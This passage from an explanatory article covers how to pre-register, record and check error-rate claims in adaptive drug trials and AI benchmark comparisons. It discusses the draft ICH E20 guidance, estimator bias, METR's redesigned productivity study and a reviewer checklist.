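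The developer should therefore name the target before seeing the results. The target can cover several benchmarks. Under a fixed-sequence test, the developer could first test the average over all benchmarks at the full α. If that succeeds, the developer tests mathematics at the full α, and then code, stopping at the first failure. By closed testing, this keeps the FWER at α as long as the order is fixed in advance. Klinglmueller and colleagues show how to change the order at an interim look while still controlling the FWER at α. The new first test is run at the conditional error that the joint hypothesis had under the old order, and each benchmark must also pass a test at its own conditional error.

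A developer can also tune a mixture too closely to its target. Olmix chooses proportions to improve predicted performance on a suite of tasks, 52 of them in the main study, and the evaluation uses the same kind of score on the same suite. The gain is useful to someone who cares about those tasks, but part of it may come from data that resemble them and may not carry over to other tasks. Testing on new questions from the same tasks would remove the luck that comes from reusing a benchmark, but would leave the advantage from that resemblance unchanged. To claim a general improvement, the developer has to keep some whole tasks out of the search and report the results on those.

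LARE avoids this problem because its weights depend only on the training loss. Li and colleagues used MMLU and GSM8K scores to choose the optimizer for their main experiments, but they made that choice with equal weights, and both sides of each later comparison used the same optimizer.

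## What to record, and how to check an error-rate claim

A target, a planned sample size or a set of weights protects the error rate only if the investigators chose it in advance. The published result doesn't show when they made these choices, so readers need a record.

The original plan is the most important thing to record. Suppose the investigators in the drug trial never wrote down their total of 200 patients. After an interim score of 1.8, they could say they had always planned for 119, which would give a conditional error of 0.219 instead of 0.166. If they named the most favourable total after every interim result, the overall error rate would be 0.0616, the same as in the worst case for an ordinary test.

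### The entries

The table shows a record for the drug trial and for the comparison of two frozen models.

| Entry | Drug trial | Comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Drug no better than placebo; α = 0.025; z-test on 200 patients; one look at 100 | B no better than A over the pool; α = 0.025; paired z-test on 1,000 questions; one look at 500 |
| Each look | Date, 100 patients, score 1.20 | Date, 500 questions, score 1.22 |
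| Who saw what | Names, and every outcome they saw, by arm or pooled | Names, and every score they saw, including other benchmarks |
| Conditional error | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| New design | 400 new patients, bar of 1.572 | 2,000 new questions, bar of 1.552 |
| Everything dropped | Arms, subgroups, outcomes | Prompts, checkpoints, settings, failed runs |

Investigators have to write the first entry before any results arrive, and the new design after the interim look but before the first new result. A dated file on their own computer is weak proof of when they wrote either one. They can instead give the file to someone outside the team, or publish a hash of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file.

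The third entry matters because A is correct only if it accounts for everything the investigators knew. If they had also seen scans of patients who were still being followed, a reader needs to know that before accepting 0.058. The last entry shows how many candidates the winner beat. Numbering training runs automatically makes this entry easier to check, because any missing number has to be explained.

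### What drug regulators ask for

The FDA's E20 draft is the most detailed official list of such requirements. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, endorsed the text for consultation in June 2025. The FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". The ICH Assembly next had the chance to adopt a final version at its mid-year and November meetings in 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists one final guideline from the first meeting, on good clinical practice. After the second, RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported the adoption of a guideline on how long medicines keep. Neither announcement establishes that E20 is final, so sponsors should check its status before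 relying on the wording. Until ICH agrees on a final text, regional guidance stays in force. In the United States, that is an FDA guidance from November 2019, which shares E20's core principles, according to MedPath's *ICH releases draft E20 guideline on adaptive clinical trial designs*.

Under E20, sponsors have to submit the plan to regulators before the trial starts. The plan gives the number and timing of the interim analyses, the rule sponsors expect to follow at each one, the smallest and largest possible sample sizes, and the methods for the final test and estimate. Sponsors also have to explain why the trial needs to adapt and compare its design with alternatives, including one that doesn't adapt.

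Choosing the maximum sample size is partly a medical decision. A trial of 200 patients needs an observed benefit of about 0.28 standard deviations to reach significance, while an ordinary trial of 500 needs only about 0.18. Sponsors who allow for the larger trial therefore have to judge beforehand whether a benefit that small would be worth having.

For some designs, the error rate can't be calculated with a formula, so sponsors have to simulate the trial many times with a drug that does nothing. The FDA draft suggests 100,000 or more repetitions for each set of assumptions. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated error rate near 0.025 has a standard error of 0.005, so a design with a true rate of 0.033 could easily pass. With 100,000, the standard error is 0.0005. More repetitions don't help with assumptions the sponsor left out, such as a higher response rate on placebo. In the draft, the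 FDA also expects extra justification for any design whose error rate is estimated by simulation. The report to regulators includes the random seed and, for custom software, the code.

The draft gives the most practical detail on access to interim results. An independent committee reviews the unblinded data, and a separate group of statisticians, preferably from outside the sponsoring company, prepares the committee's reports. The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, such as a new sample size, which the sponsor should be able to carry out without seeing any results. If the sponsor wants some access, it needs a compelling reason and a detailed log of who saw which data.

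These precautions are meant to prevent changes in how a trial is run after an interim look, but the new sample size can itself reveal the interim result. The FDA draft describes several ways to limit this. Sponsors can keep the formula in a confidential appendix and tell hospitals only that recruitment is not finished. They can also use a rule with few possible sample sizes. If every interim score between 0.5 and 1.6 leads to 400 new patients, someone who hears the number learns only that the score was in that range. This is less efficient, because a score of 1.6 needs far fewer than 400 new patients.

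After the trial, the sponsor submits the original plans, the interim results, the decisions, and the minutes of the committee's meetings, including the closed ones. It must explain every departure from the plan and report whether recruitment, adherence or the results shifted after the interim analysis.

### Rules made in advance and changes nobody planned

Müller and Schäfer's proof covers unplanned changes, but the draft E20 guideline does not. Its scope excludes amendments that the monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results and redesigns based entirely on another study. The draft doesn't forbid these changes, but a sponsor who makes one can't cite E20 to support it.

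Regulators want a plan for reasons the proof doesn't address. Power and average sample size depend on the rule for making changes, so nobody can calculate them in advance if the investigators decide as they go. A written rule for a blinded change gives outsiders some assurance that nobody looked at unblinded data. A plan also lets the monitoring committee say in advance whether it is willing to apply the rule.

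The two positions are closer than the scope suggests. For sample-size changes based on the observed benefit, the FDA draft recommends tests that stay valid if the committee departs from the rule, such as a combination test with preset weights. Its main example is a trial that will continue with the more effective of two doses. If the two are about equally effective and the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, the committee should be free to pick the lower dose. The sponsor writes down the rule it expects to follow and the reasons it might depart from it, and the test controls the error rate either way.

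Investigators can prepare in the same way for changes they can't foresee. The ELAIN protocol did so by naming Müller and Schäfer's principle. A clause like that fixes the plan from which everyone will compute A and makes it harder to choose a convenient method afterwards, but it doesn't bring an unforeseen change within E20's scope.

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and trade groups praised the guideline overall. Their main complaint was the burden of justifying an adaptive design, which seemed to them greater than for a conventional one. The comments that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published include a more favorable one from ACRO, an association of companies that run trials for drug makers. ACRO considers the lack of an international standard a hurdle so far and wants the final text to encourage new designs.

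The complaint is partly fair, because a fixed design also rests on guesses about the benefit and the spread of outcomes, and a sponsor who guesses badly can waste a whole trial. But it is still worth asking sponsors to compare their design with simpler ones. Without that comparison, the sponsor of a trial like Jennison's schizophrenia example would not find out that a group sequential design does slightly better. A blinded change based only on the spread of outcomes carries much less risk, so it would be reasonable to ask less of the sponsor.

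### A valid test with a biased estimate

Even if a test has exactly the right error rate, the ordinary estimate of the benefit can be too high on average.

In the group sequential version of the drug trial, the bar is 2.18 at both looks. The observed benefit after 100 patients has a standard error of 0.2, so a trial can stop there only if the observed benefit is at least 0.44. If the true benefit is 0.24, the estimate from every trial that stops early is too high. The table gives the average of the ordinary estimate, calculated from the normal distribution.

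| True benefit | Trials that stop at the look | Average estimate if they stop | Average estimate if they continue | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 16% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | 43% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 79% | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The bias can be removed either on average over all trials or among only the trials that continue. The average of the first 100 patients is unbiased over all trials, because the investigators always collect those data, but it ignores the later data. A better estimator uses the final result to calculate the expected first-stage average, given that the trial continued. For example, if a trial continues and the observed benefit over all 200 patients is 0.33, the estimate is 0.275. This estimator is also unbiased over all trials, but it leaves the estimates from stopped trials unchanged, at 0.58 on average for a true benefit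 of 0.40, and compensates by lowering the estimates from trials that continue. The second 100 patients alone give an unbiased estimate for the trials that continue, but with a larger standard error.

A changed sample size causes a milder problem, and a confidence interval built from the combination test deals with it. Suppose the interim score is 1.2 and 400 new patients give a score of 1.6. If the true benefit is δ, the expected scores are 5δ and 10δ. The interval contains every δ for which

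−1.96 ≤ √½·(1.2 − 5δ) + √½·(1.6 − 10δ) ≤ 1.96

which gives 0.002 to 0.371. Setting the middle expression to zero gives an estimate of 0.187, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The plain average over all 500 patients is 0.176, so the choice hardly matters in this case.

The choice of interval matters more when the result is close. With scores of 0.5 and 2.1, the ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from 0.013 to 0.363 and excludes zero, although the valid test does not reject the null hypothesis. The interval from the combination test runs from −0.011 to 0.358 and includes zero. Investigators who use a special test but report the ordinary interval can therefore contradict themselves.

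Picking a winner also biases the estimate. Suppose a developer trains eight models on each of three new data mixtures, and all three are exactly as good as the default. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the leading mixture's average will be about 0.3 points too high. After 16 more runs each of that mixture and the default, the pooled estimate of its lead is still 0.1 points too high. The new runs alone give an unbiased estimate, but the pooled estimate is closer to the truth on average, with a typical error of 0.30 points compared with 0.35. Under the FDA draft, however, the estimate of a confirmatory trial's main result should have little or no bias, and sponsors must examine both bias and typical error.

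According to the same draft, the overestimate remains even if investigators choose a treatment by a different measure that predicts the main one. A developer who selects a checkpoint by its loss and reports its benchmark accuracy should therefore expect some of the same bias.

### Records in AI research

A developer who publishes a benchmark score doesn't normally have to file a plan first, and much of the guidance is voluntary. Early in 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations and a report on statistical models for analysing them. The report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions, which helps developers state the null hypothesis. A developer who adds questions after looking at interim results would still need the other entries in the record.

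In February 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publicly described an unplanned change to a study. In its first study of developer productivity, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI tools than on tasks assigned to forbid them. When METR began a second study in August 2025, many programmers were reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

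In the results METR published, programmers from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considered these figures unreliable, thought they probably understated the speed-up, and decided to redesign the experiment.

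The conditional error method could not have fixed that study. The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps most, so the remaining tasks were a poor sample of the programmers' work, and collecting more of them would have made the estimate more precise without correcting its bias. A redesigned experiment needs its own null hypothesis and the full α. METR's account is a useful record because it includes the reason for the change and the results that came before it.

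Restricting access to interim scores is easier in some AI studies than in others. Frozen models answer the same way no matter who has seen the interim score, so the developer mainly has to keep the prompts and the grader fixed. In a comparison of training recipes, staff who know that recipe B is ahead may restart its failed runs sooner or spend longer tuning it. The team can write the rules for restarts and tuning beforehand, and someone outside the team can withhold the scores until the last run finishes.

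Few developers would do this for everyday decisions, and they don't need to. For exploratory trials, the FDA draft allows sponsors to describe general principles for changes instead of an exact rule, because a separate trial will usually check the finding. A developer who changes a data mixture by judgement can do the same, as long as the final claim is based on new runs or new questions.

### Questions for a reviewer

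The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Which null hypothesis did the test reject? The claim fails if the conclusion is narrower or broader than that hypothesis, for example if the test covered two outcomes jointly and the headline names one.

2. When did the investigators fix the original plan, and who else can confirm the date? Be suspicious if the planned sample size first appears in the final report, or if nobody can show the weights of a combination test from before the first look.

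3. What did they count as a unit? The p-value is too small if the sample size includes repeated answers to one question, several checkpoints from one run, or questions about the same passage treated as independent.

4. What did people know when they made the change? Trouble is likely if they had seen scans, learning curves or other early data on units whose later results count in the second stage.

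5. Does the conditional error come out the same when you recompute it? You need the planned size, the size at the look, the interim score and the critical value. A missing score is a bad sign. So is any positive value for a study that had already reached its planned end without rejecting.

6. Are all the second-stage data new, and did the test exist before they did? The guarantee fails if an extended run or a reused set of questions supplies part of the second p-value, or if the new bar has no date.

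7. Did anything besides the sample size change? Look for a new grader, prompt, model version or eligibility rule, and for a marked difference between the results of the two stages that nobody explains.

8. How many arms, runs, prompts and benchmarks did they drop? Gaps in the run numbers are a warning, as is a significance level that takes no account of the candidates that lost.

9. If the error rate comes from simulation, which cases did it cover? A few thousand repetitions under one convenient set of assumptions can't establish a rate of 0.025.

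10. Do the estimate and interval come from the same method as the test? If the interval excludes zero and the valid test does not reject, they don't. An estimate that includes the data used to pick the winner, with no correction, is probably too high.
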